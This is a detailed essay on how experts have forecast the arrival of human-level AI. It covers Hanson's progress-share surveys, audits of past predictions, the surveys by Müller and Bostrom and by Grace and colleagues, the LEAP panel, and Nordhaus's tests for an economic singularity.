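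In 2016 AI Impacts put Hanson's question to a larger group, as part of a survey of machine learning researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people invited replied to the survey, and 111 of them answered this question. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording, which is more careful than Hanson's. The question defines three levels for the respondent's own area: A is where the area was when they started working in it, B is where it is now, and C is where AI software would have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks the area studies. Respondents estimated the share of the distance from A to C that the area had covered, and said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time there.

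| Respondents | Median years left from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in their area | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years in their area | 86 | 2106 |
| Less than 10 years in their area | 24 | 2044 |
| Area is machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| Area is narrower, such as robotics | 44 | 2064 |

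Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said progress in their area was accelerating, compared with four of the nine people who answered that part of Hanson's question. The 36-year median also matches the survey result from asking respondents directly for a date, though other ways of asking gave less consistent results.

Hanson had questioned only people with at least twenty years in a field, and he wondered whether this explained the gap between 36 years and 372. AI Impacts found that experience explained part of it. The answers of the most experienced respondents implied 142 years, but there were only eight of them, so a few different answers could have changed that figure a lot.

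The pattern across all 107 usable answers is more informative, because newcomers' answers implied 24 years and veterans' implied far more. Acceleration could explain this, since someone who joined recently has seen only the faster years. But if a field's pace doubled every ten years, a researcher who joined twenty years ago might extrapolate to 380 years and one who joined five years ago to about 240, a much smaller gap than the nearly sixfold one between the eight veterans and the newcomers. Either some areas were speeding up much more than that, or newcomers overrated the progress they had seen, which AI Impacts also considers possible.

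Respondents who answered for machine learning as a whole implied an earlier date than those who answered for narrower areas, which is odd because the whole field can hardly reach human level before its parts do. AI Impacts left out four answers that put an area at or beyond human level, because it wanted to know about the work that remained. This makes the median later than it would be if those areas counted as finished.

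### Why Hanson preferred shares to dates

Hanson knew that researchers asked directly for a date usually said forty or fifty years. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he explained why he trusted their answers about progress more. People thinking about something distant and abstract, he said, rely on simple theories and forget the messy details. Most people expect to have a happy marriage, but when asked whether a particular relationship will go well next week, they think about everything that might go wrong. Researchers asked when human-level AI will arrive tend to think in the abstract way, but when asked about progress on problems they have worked on for twenty years, they know the remaining obstacles.

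He also pointed out that researchers contradict themselves about dates. They expect machines that can do almost everything to arrive long before most jobs are lost, though employers would presumably use the machines if they were cheaper than workers.

Experience also matters because someone who knows little about AI may see a program such as AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and conclude that machines will soon be able to do anything. People in the 1960s thought the same about chess. An experienced researcher can list the simplifications that made Go manageable and that other tasks lack.

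Hanson based his case for a constant pace on the history of innovation, in which he thought most progress consisted of many small advances and a few larger ones. He pointed to the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, which have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and to citations of academic papers, which follow a similar distribution in every field. He accepted that AlphaGo was a larger step than a perfectly smooth trend would produce, but thought it no larger than other jumps in seventy years of computing. If he is right, the average pace over the past twenty years should be a fair guide to the next twenty.

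He considered past experience a good guide only while researchers work on similar problems with similar tools, people and incentives. In 2019 he saw no sign that the AI boom of the time differed from earlier ones, and he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Bergal (2019), one of his interviewers, suspected that this explained much of his disagreement with people who wanted more work on AI risks.

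Katja Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already offered an explanation that favours Hanson. People asked when their own project will finish tend to name a date far too early, and extrapolating from similar past work is usually more accurate. Hanson's method is only partly an extrapolation, however, because the share used in the division is a personal judgement about the distance to something nobody has yet built.

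### Fifteen people and an unmarked scale

Hanson's sample was about fifteen people he happened to meet. Grace suggests that he may have chanced on slow fields or on researchers who are hard to impress, or that people may tend to agree with him, since he asked in conversation and the answers matched his own. Norvig, for instance, had just been to one of Hanson's talks, and replied that he agreed with two earlier respondents. The 2016 survey reduces this problem, but it covered only machine learning and left out analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, two of the fields where Hanson's respondents had seen little progress.

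The respondents may not have meant the same thing by human level either. Rossi put constraint reasoning 10 per cent of the way there, while Faltings and Kautz put constraint satisfaction, which is nearly the same field, beyond it. This may be because computers easily beat people at making a timetable once somebody has written down the rules, but are much worse at finding out what the rules should be. Meese studies how people see, so his 5 per cent may describe how well scientists understand human vision rather than how well machines can see.

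A deeper problem is that the result depends on the units. Suppose a saver has $1,000, wants $1 million, and doubles her money every ten years. After twenty years she has $4,000. In dollars, she has covered 0.3 per cent of the distance, and Hanson's formula gives over 6,000 more years. In doublings, she has completed two out of ten, or 20 per cent, and the formula correctly gives about 80 more years. A researcher who says "5 per cent" does not specify which scale they mean, and may never have thought about it.

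Grace also mentions that researchers might measure their progress as a fraction of what remains and expect that fraction to grow exponentially, but not think of steady exponential growth as acceleration. They could then truthfully report that they had covered a small share of the distance at a steady pace, and still expect human-level AI within forty years.

Even if each answer is right, the answers are hard to combine because the fields progress at different rates. At a constant pace, Cardie's answer implies that language would take 80 years, while Husfeldt's implies that human-understandable explanation would take nearly 4,000. The median is the time by which half of the fields would reach human level, but nobody has shown that human-level AI needs exactly half of them.

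### Constant progress and growing computers

Extending the survey's pace for centuries also implies an implausible increase in computing power. In the twenty years before 2012, the computing available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold, so Hanson's respondents were describing how far a field gets when its computing grows that much. Another 372 years at the same pace would contain 18.6 such periods, and computing would grow by a factor of 1000^18.6, or about 10^56.

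Treating spending and prices separately gives a similar figure. If spending on the largest training run grows with the world economy at 3.5 per cent a year, it rises more than 300,000-fold in 372 years. If the price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years, a dollar buys 10^48 times as much computing after the same period. Together, these changes multiply the computing used in the largest run by more than 10^53. OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the largest language models of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so the largest training run of 2392 would use more than 10^76.

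No computer will ever perform that many operations. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and at room temperature the energy in all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth would erase only about 10^55 bits. Evolution produced human intelligence with far less computing. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in the history of life had together performed about 10^41 operations. Even the 142-year figure from the 2016 veterans implies more operations than that.

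If AI is held back by the lack of a theory, as John McCarthy and Allen thought, extra computers would not help, and the absurd total would not show how long the theory will take. But the researchers in the 2016 survey thought computing mattered more than that. AI Impacts told them that hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years and asked how much less progress AI would have made had they fallen by a factor of only 5. The median answer was 50 per cent less, compared with 30 per cent less if there had been half as many researchers. The hardware answer is close to what one would expect if every doubling of computing brought the same amount of progress, because a factor of 5 contains a little over half as many doublings as a factor of 20.

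Hanson could not easily use this reply either, because he has suggested that researchers may always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms, most of which they cannot explore until hardware improves. He has also measured the distance in economic doublings instead of years. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries contain twenty doublings. He argued that if brain emulations arrived halfway through and the economy then doubled every month, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. His forecast of centuries therefore applies only if growth stays at its present pace, and it covers only AI that researchers design step by step. In an article written after GPT-3 appeared, he guessed that emulations were a bit more likely than AI based on language models to reach human level first.

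If progress does depend on growing inputs, the assumption most likely to be wrong is that each thousandfold increase in computing will always cover the same share of the distance. This assumption amounts to Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", the rule that software gains only a fixed amount each time hardware grows by a given factor. The evolution of the human brain suggests that the last part of the distance may be shorter than it looks. The ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, after more than 99 per cent of the history of life, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet few researchers would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities had covered 99 per cent of the distance.

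The inputs are also growing faster than they used to. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, found that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, a figure listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes less than six years instead of the twenty it used to take. Even if each thousandfold increase still covered only 5 per cent of the distance, a field with 95 per cent left would need about 110 years instead of 380. The comparison is rough because world capacity isn't the same as the computing available to one research group, and neither can grow at this rate for a century.

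### The answers against the AI of 2026

The constant-pace forecasts are specific enough to check. Mitchell put analogical reasoning at 5 per cent in 2012, which at a quarter of a point a year would rise to 8.5 per cent by 2026. Mitchell knew the field well, having built a program called Copycat with Douglas Hofstadter that solved puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" In 2023 psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their analogy tests, which included letter puzzles of this kind.

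In a 2024 study with Martha Lewis, Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and the language models of the time did much worse while people still did well. Later models improved quickly on unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-1, a test published in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of the puzzles in 2024, and the company's o3 model solved 87.5 per cent that December, though with a very large amount of computing. Analogy also includes noticing that a remembered event resembles a present one, which these puzzles don't test, but the estimate of 8.5 per cent is still much too low.

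The error for language is larger. Cardie's estimate of 20 per cent in 2013 implies 33 per cent by 2026, and Kautz's estimate of 10 per cent in 2016 implies 15 per cent. The main goals of the field in the early 1990s were translation, summarising, conversation and answering questions, and language models now do all of them at or near the level of a capable person. They also handle most of the deeper questions that Norvig thought were far off. By Hanson's rule, which judges a field by its old aims, language processing covered most of the remaining distance in thirteen years. At Cardie's pace, the full remaining distance would have taken eighty years.

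Kautz had noticed the acceleration by 2016, and his remark about the previous five years turned out to be a better guide than his percentage. The same was true for the two-thirds of respondents in the 2016 survey who said their areas were speeding up. Hanson's condition about similar tools explains much of the failure. Most of the twenty years his respondents judged came before researchers trained large neural networks on most problems, and nearly every field on his list later adopted that method.

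Robotics fits the old forecasts better. Legault's 5 per cent in 2016 implies 7.5 per cent by 2026, and Dollar's figure for grasping implies less than 2 per cent. Both are probably too low, since robots trained with neural networks can now pick up many objects that they were not trained on. But they still handle such objects less reliably than people do, and working in a household is much harder for them than holding a conversation. If human-level AI has to do physical work as well as a person, it therefore depends on progress in one of the slowest fields on Hanson's list, whereas Good's intelligence explosion requires only that machines be good at designing machines.

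## Surveys of experts and audits of past predictions, 2011 to 2025

Robin Hanson asked researchers about past progress because he distrusted the dates they gave when asked directly for a forecast. Such dates are still the most common evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. AI Impacts counted about 1,300 public predictions by 2018. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote that they knew of 19 surveys that had asked for dates, going back to Donald Michie's in 1972. Two researchers tried in 2012 to find out how reliable such predictions are.

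### Ninety-five predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for patterns in those 95.

The predictions came in many forms, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median of a group's answers. Vernor Vinge's "2005 to 2030" therefore became 2017, 24 years after Vinge wrote. Some phrases were ambiguous, such as "within thirty years", which could mean an end date thirty years away or a range starting today, with its midpoint fifteen years away.

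The predictions often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95, or 36 per cent, were for dates 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent forecasters might well be repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because any collection of failed predictions will contain mostly short-range ones, whether or not forecasters are biased. For example, a prediction made in 1980 that human-level AI was twenty years away could have failed by 2012, but a prediction of fifty years could not.

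Armstrong and Sotala also doubted the predictions because of psychologists' research on expert judgement. Experts do well at repetitive tasks when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody has built human-level AI before, and someone who predicts it in thirty years must wait thirty years to find out whether they were right.

Armstrong and Sotala also separated progress by "grind" from progress by "insight". Managers can estimate fairly well how long a large but familiar project, such as a video game, will take. It is much harder to predict when someone will have an unexpected idea. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. Mathematicians rarely tried to say when someone would prove it. Forecasters who base their dates on computer hardware treat AI as grind, and Armstrong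 and Sotala accepted such forecasts only if the forecaster could show that no new insight was necessary, which most had not tried to do.

### An error in a spreadsheet

The best-known finding of the 2012 paper, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, was a mistake, though critics of AI forecasting often repeated it. The paper reported that over a third of predictions in each group fell in the 16-to-25-year range (21 of 62 for experts and 13 of 33 for non-experts).

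AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the mistake to one column of the data, which recorded how each person had reached a prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority", meaning roughly that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained opinion. Armstrong and Sotala had read the column as a record of who was an expert, so an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups, so Armstrong and Sotala's paper partly compared people with themselves. The two agreed that they had made the error.

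Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the predictors' occupations. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts had meanwhile removed duplicates and doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions, and calculated median dates for the same four groups. In the table, "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on human-level AI.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date in predictions since 2000 |
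|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ a great deal, though the last column rests on only 41 predictions, six of them from futurists and six from "others". Ordinary AI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years later than AGI researchers did. This gap doesn't show which group is right, because people who think human-level AI is close have more reason to work on it, so the field will attract optimists. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this bias makes the dates in collections of predictions too early, by something on the order of decades, because AI and AGI researchers supply so many of them.

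Publication adds a smaller bias, because people who expect a revolution soon are more likely to announce it than people who expect little change for a century. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares public statements with survey answers from similar people, and estimates that this bias moves the median prediction by less than a decade.

### The Maes–Garreau claim

Another popular explanation for early dates is that forecasters hope to be saved from death. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that several male colleagues expected to move their minds into computers and so live forever. In a 1993 talk in Linz, she plotted the dates they predicted against the years they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, one of those colleagues, the two dates matched for each of them. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

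Kevin Kelly turned the idea into a law in his 2007 essay *The Maes-Garreau Point*, which states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He named the law partly after the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. Kelly collected all the singularity predictions he could find and reported that half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of 100 years.

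Half falls short of "most", even though the test was generous. A forty-year-old who lives to 100 has sixty years left, so almost any of the usual forecasts would fall within that time. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, so his forecast fits Kelly's version of the claim but is 27 years too late for Maes's.

Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people predict AI for about the time they expect to die. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after that date, about ten would have fallen within five years of it.

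A better test is whether the predicted wait for AI shrinks as forecasters get older. If everyone expected AI near the end of their own life, a thirty-year-old would predict it in about fifty years and a seventy-year-old in about ten. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between age and predicted wait in its version of the data, with a correlation of −0.017. A wish to live forever may influence some forecasters, but it doesn't explain why predictions cluster at around twenty years ahead.

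### Why Katja Grace thought the predictions worth something

Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, reviewed the common complaints about AI forecasts and found most of them weak. The claims about lifespans and about experts and novices had little support. Researchers had not always been wildly optimistic, either. All six statements in the dataset from before 1980 predicted AI in less than 30 years, the overall median, but later predictions had much the same spread whether people made them before or after 2000. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* adds that Michie's respondents were more cautious than the people who made those six statements.

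She was also struck by how closely recent surveys agreed. When respondents were asked for the year by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving, the answers usually fell between 2040 and 2050. The median of individual predictions made since 2000 was 2042.

Grace found little reasoning behind most predictions and suspected that they were gut reactions, which are unreliable for new and revolutionary technologies. People also used the same words for different events. Some meant a near-perfect replica of a person, and others meant software that could undercut a human worker. Some definitions required consciousness, and a few required the ability to write poetry. Grace did not trust the predictions much, but she expected them to be somewhat informative and saw few better sources.

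Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the same evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2016, largely agreed but kept a milder form of the twenty-year complaint. He suggested that when people have no idea how to build something, ten years feels like the earliest reasonable date and more than fifty feels overconfident unless they have a particular obstacle in mind, so they choose something in between. By his reading of Grace's chart, the median forecast had moved about one year later with each calendar year. This would explain how "thirty years" could stay popular for decades without forecasters copying one another.

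Muehlhauser also gave reasons to discount the agreement between surveys. Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware forecasts were well known, and many respondents had probably absorbed them. The individual predictions were not very independent either, since about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser was 70 per cent confident that human-level AI was between 10 and 120 years away. He still found the surveys somewhat informative, because the experts could have agreed that human-level AI was at least a century away, but they hadn't.

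### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the most cited of these early surveys in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports answers from 170 of the 549 people they invited. They surveyed four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of a conference on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most cited living AI researchers.

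Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents by what year the chance of its existing would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, assuming that science continued without major disruption. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the combined medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075. Response rates ranged from 10 per cent in the Greek group to 65 per cent among the AGI conference-goers, so the latter group's enthusiasm counts heavily in the combined results.

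Muehlhauser considered the most cited researchers the only well-chosen sample in any survey up to then, but only 29 of them answered. He gives their median date for a 50% chance as 2050, though AI Impacts lists 2040, the same as the median for all groups combined. Their mean was 2072, with a standard deviation of 110 years, so a few very distant dates pulled it far beyond the median.

Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon superintelligence would follow. The median respondent gave it a 10 per cent chance within two years of human-level AI and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. Most respondents therefore expected something like Good's intelligence explosion to produce superintelligence, but over decades.

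### Three surveys of conference authors

Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. To avoid relying on enthusiasts, they wrote to all of these researchers, or to a random half of them in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the last two surveys. The 2023 survey was the largest of AI researchers that they knew of. The table also includes the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used a similar sample.

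| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 27 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2060 | 41 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |

Grace and her colleagues set a harder target than Müller and Bostrom. To meet it, unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, except for tasks such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. The target is met once someone could build such machines, even if nobody uses them.

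Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average probability reached 10 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2047, so 2047 is not a median in the usual sense.

The forecast date moved by one year in the six years before the 2022 survey, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The change is too large to be sampling error. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same date as the others.

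The surveys also covered what would happen after machines could do every task. The median respondent in 2023 gave about even odds that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Yet the median chance of AI "vastly better" than people at every profession was only 10 per cent two years after machines could do every task, and 60 per cent after thirty. Counting from 2047, this puts an even chance of superintelligence between 2049 and 2077, which would make Kurzweil's date of 2045 early but not unreasonably so.

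Some of the respondents' shorter-term forecasts can already be tested. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander credits the 352 respondents of 2016 with foreseeing an AI revolution that everyone else missed. They expected AI to translate languages by 2024 and write good high-school essays by 2026, and both forecasts were close or slightly late. Respondents to the later surveys had trouble recognising how far AI had come. They gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 shared tasks, even though AI had improved enormously.

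### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In 2023 Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. An occupation counted as fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour meant that every occupation was fully automatable. These respondents' date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

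The dates for automating all tasks and all occupations ought to be close together. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do the surgeon's job. If anything, the date for occupations should come first, because some tasks aren't part of any occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

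Thinking about a particular job probably brings its difficulties to mind, which is also why Hanson asked about particular fields. Respondents even expected machines to take over their own work, AI research, later than other respondents expected machines to do every task. But the specific questions could equally be distracting people. Someone who has just pictured robots replacing the last surgeon may, despite the instructions, be thinking about hospitals and patients instead of technical feasibility.

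The estimates also depended on the form of the question. Half the respondents named the years in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave the chance for fixed periods, such as 10 and 20 years. Both groups had the same definition of human-level AI, but those who named years put it 17 years away and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Because the change in wording doubled the estimate, the combined figure of 24 years is not a precise measure of expert opinion.

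Grace and colleagues also repeated the 2016 question about fractional progress toward human-level performance. At a constant pace, the median area of AI research would reach that level in 19 years. This estimate agrees with the dates for tasks and makes the date for occupations look even stranger.

### Named experts, 2017 and 2018

Anonymous surveys don't show who gave which forecast. In June 2017 *IEEE Spectrum* asked Kurzweil, Brooks and several others when computers would be as capable as the human brain. Its headline summed up the answers: "Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away".

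The writer Martin Ford found a similar disagreement the next year, when he asked 23 leading figures in AI for his book *Architects of Intelligence* to name the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of human-level AI. Eighteen answered. Kurzweil said 2029 and Brooks said 2200, while the other sixteen would only give a date anonymously. The average was 2099, and 14 of the 18 dates were more than thirty years ahead.

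Kurzweil relied on exponential growth in computing, but Brooks thought people misuse exponentials. In an October 2017 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, he gave the example of Apple's iPod music player. From 2002 to 2007, the storage in a $400 iPod rose from 10 to 160 gigabytes. If it had kept doubling every year, a $400 iPod would have held 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone held 256. Engineers could have gone further, but nobody needed to carry that much music. A trend can therefore stop for lack of demand, though demand for computing to train AI has so far only grown.

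Brooks's other main argument was that people credit machines with more understanding than they have. Someone who correctly describes a photograph as "people playing Frisbee in a park" will also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether anyone can eat one. A program of 2017 could produce the same description without knowing any of this. This is a good objection to predictions of an early date, but it is now a much weaker argument for 2200, since today's language models answer such questions easily.

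### How many experts thought thirty years too early

The surveys mostly publish medians and averages, which show whether the middle of expert opinion was above or below thirty years, but not exactly how many people were on each side. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, fewer than half the respondents gave a date more than thirty years away for a 50% chance of human-level AI, but more than half of the most cited researchers did, if Muehlhauser's figure is right. The combined forecasts from 2016, 2019 and 2022 gave human-level AI less than a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years. Researchers who called "thirty years" optimistic in those years were therefore in the mainstream of their field.

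By 2023, experts' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who named a year for machines doing every task expected it in less than thirty years. Those who gave probabilities for fixed periods expected it to take slightly more than thirty years, and those asked about every occupation expected it to take far longer.

A survey with 2,778 respondents can measure average opinion to within a few years, but if they have all read the same news and make the same mistake, a larger sample won't correct it. The people who answered were reasonably typical of those invited, partly because Grace and her colleagues offered each of them $50 and kept the invitation vague. Researchers in industry and those with over 1,000 citations were less likely to reply, but citations and years in the field made no significant difference to the dates they gave. Most respondents were experts on building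 AI, but only 7.6 per cent had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would come.

The surveys also do not show how respondents chose their dates. Someone who answered "2047" may have extended a trend in computing, counted the discoveries that still seemed to be needed, or repeated a date from a podcast.

### Whether scaling is enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American scientific society for the field, ran a survey for its report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, had told Hanson ten years earlier that constraint reasoning was a tenth of the way to human level.

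The result means that roughly three-quarters of respondents thought the remaining work included some new insight as well as routine work. News reports often treated this as evidence against early dates, but the question didn't mention dates. A researcher can think that AGI needs one more idea and expect somebody to have it next year. To estimate the rate of discovery, the AAAI would also have had to ask how many new ideas were necessary and how often such ideas come along.

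The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing. In the months before the report appeared, AI companies had begun training language models to reason step by step through problems, rewarding them for correct answers. Some respondents may have counted this as a current approach and others as one of the new ideas that scaling lacked.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel that answers new questions every few weeks, aiming to fix some of these problems. It recruited more than three hundred experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, as well as superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words in total to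 explain their answers. Many questions concern the next few years, so the panel's forecasts can be scored, which supplies the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing.

One early question described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. In the slow-progress scenario, it is a useful assistant but doesn't transform anything. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, experts on average gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance and slow progress 28 per cent, leaving about half for the scenario in between.

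A reader disputed this summary in the comments and then at length in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025). The question had asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, which isn't the same as the probability of the scenario. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 per cent of colleagues to be so impressed that they call it rapid. The expert would answer "23 per cent" for rapid progress while giving it no chance. The question also offered no option below "slow" for an expert who thought AI would barely improve.

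The critic also cited an earlier study by the same institute to show how much wording can matter. The study asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When they answered with odds of one in some number, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Experts who work with numbers would probably be more consistent, but the doubled wait in Grace's survey shows that wording affects them too. The 23 per cent suggests that the panel took rapid progress seriously, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

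The panel's forecasts for particular tests are easier to judge, and some were too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent of one recent set, though the problems change over time and a later set might have been harder.

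Forecasters who expected human-level AI much sooner did better over the same year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in an open survey about 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Their combined forecasts were about right on benchmark scores and too low on AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the typical participant, with some deliberate oversimplification, as a junior AI professional who worries that AI could have horrible consequences. Because participants chose to take part, their median date doesn't show what the field as a whole believes. One year of accurate benchmark forecasts is also weak evidence for a date five years away, though most forecasts in this debate have been tested even less.

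Grace's respondents in 2023 expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, around 2050, about twenty years after it could write a best-selling novel. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040. The middle half of the experts gave answers from 30 to 81 per cent, and the most sceptical tenth gave 10 per cent or less. Armstrong and Sotala would probably have expected such a wide spread, because one of the seven is the Riemann hypothesis, their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict.

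## Economists' tests for an approaching singularity, 2015 to 2021

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, looked in US economic statistics for signs that the economy was already changing in the way a singularity would require. Surveys of when experts expect human-level AI can't show this. He circulated a draft in 2015, revised it as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), and published the final article in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (Nordhaus, 2021). For his tests, he defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, a rate at which output doubles in less than four years.

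### A model in which computing takes over

The cost of computing fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, but Nordhaus argues that this need not matter much for the economy as a whole. People can't eat electronic output, and producing almost anything also takes labour, energy and materials. The effect on the economy depends on how readily computing can replace these other inputs.

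Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1.25 means that when computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use 1.25 per cent more computing per worker, so computing's share of their spending grows. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only 0.8 per cent more, and computing's share shrinks even as computers improve.

In Nordhaus's model that share determines growth:

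growth of output = c × growth of effective capital + (1 − c) × growth of labour

Here c is capital's share of income, and effective capital measures machines by what they can do, so a computer that becomes twice as fast counts as two. If the elasticity is below 1, c falls toward zero and output eventually grows no faster than the labour force. If it is exactly 1, c stays the same and growth is steady. If it is above 1, c rises toward 1, and the economy comes to consist almost entirely of information capital that produces more information capital. Because that capital also improves every year, the growth rate keeps rising.

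Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about seventy years. By year 80 wages were rising by 200 per cent a year, although workers' share of total income was approaching zero. Robin Hanson, summarising the 2015 draft in *Failed Singularity Model*, pointed out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. In the long run output follows the double exponential pattern that Ray Kurzweil saw in computing, so it never becomes infinite at a finite date.

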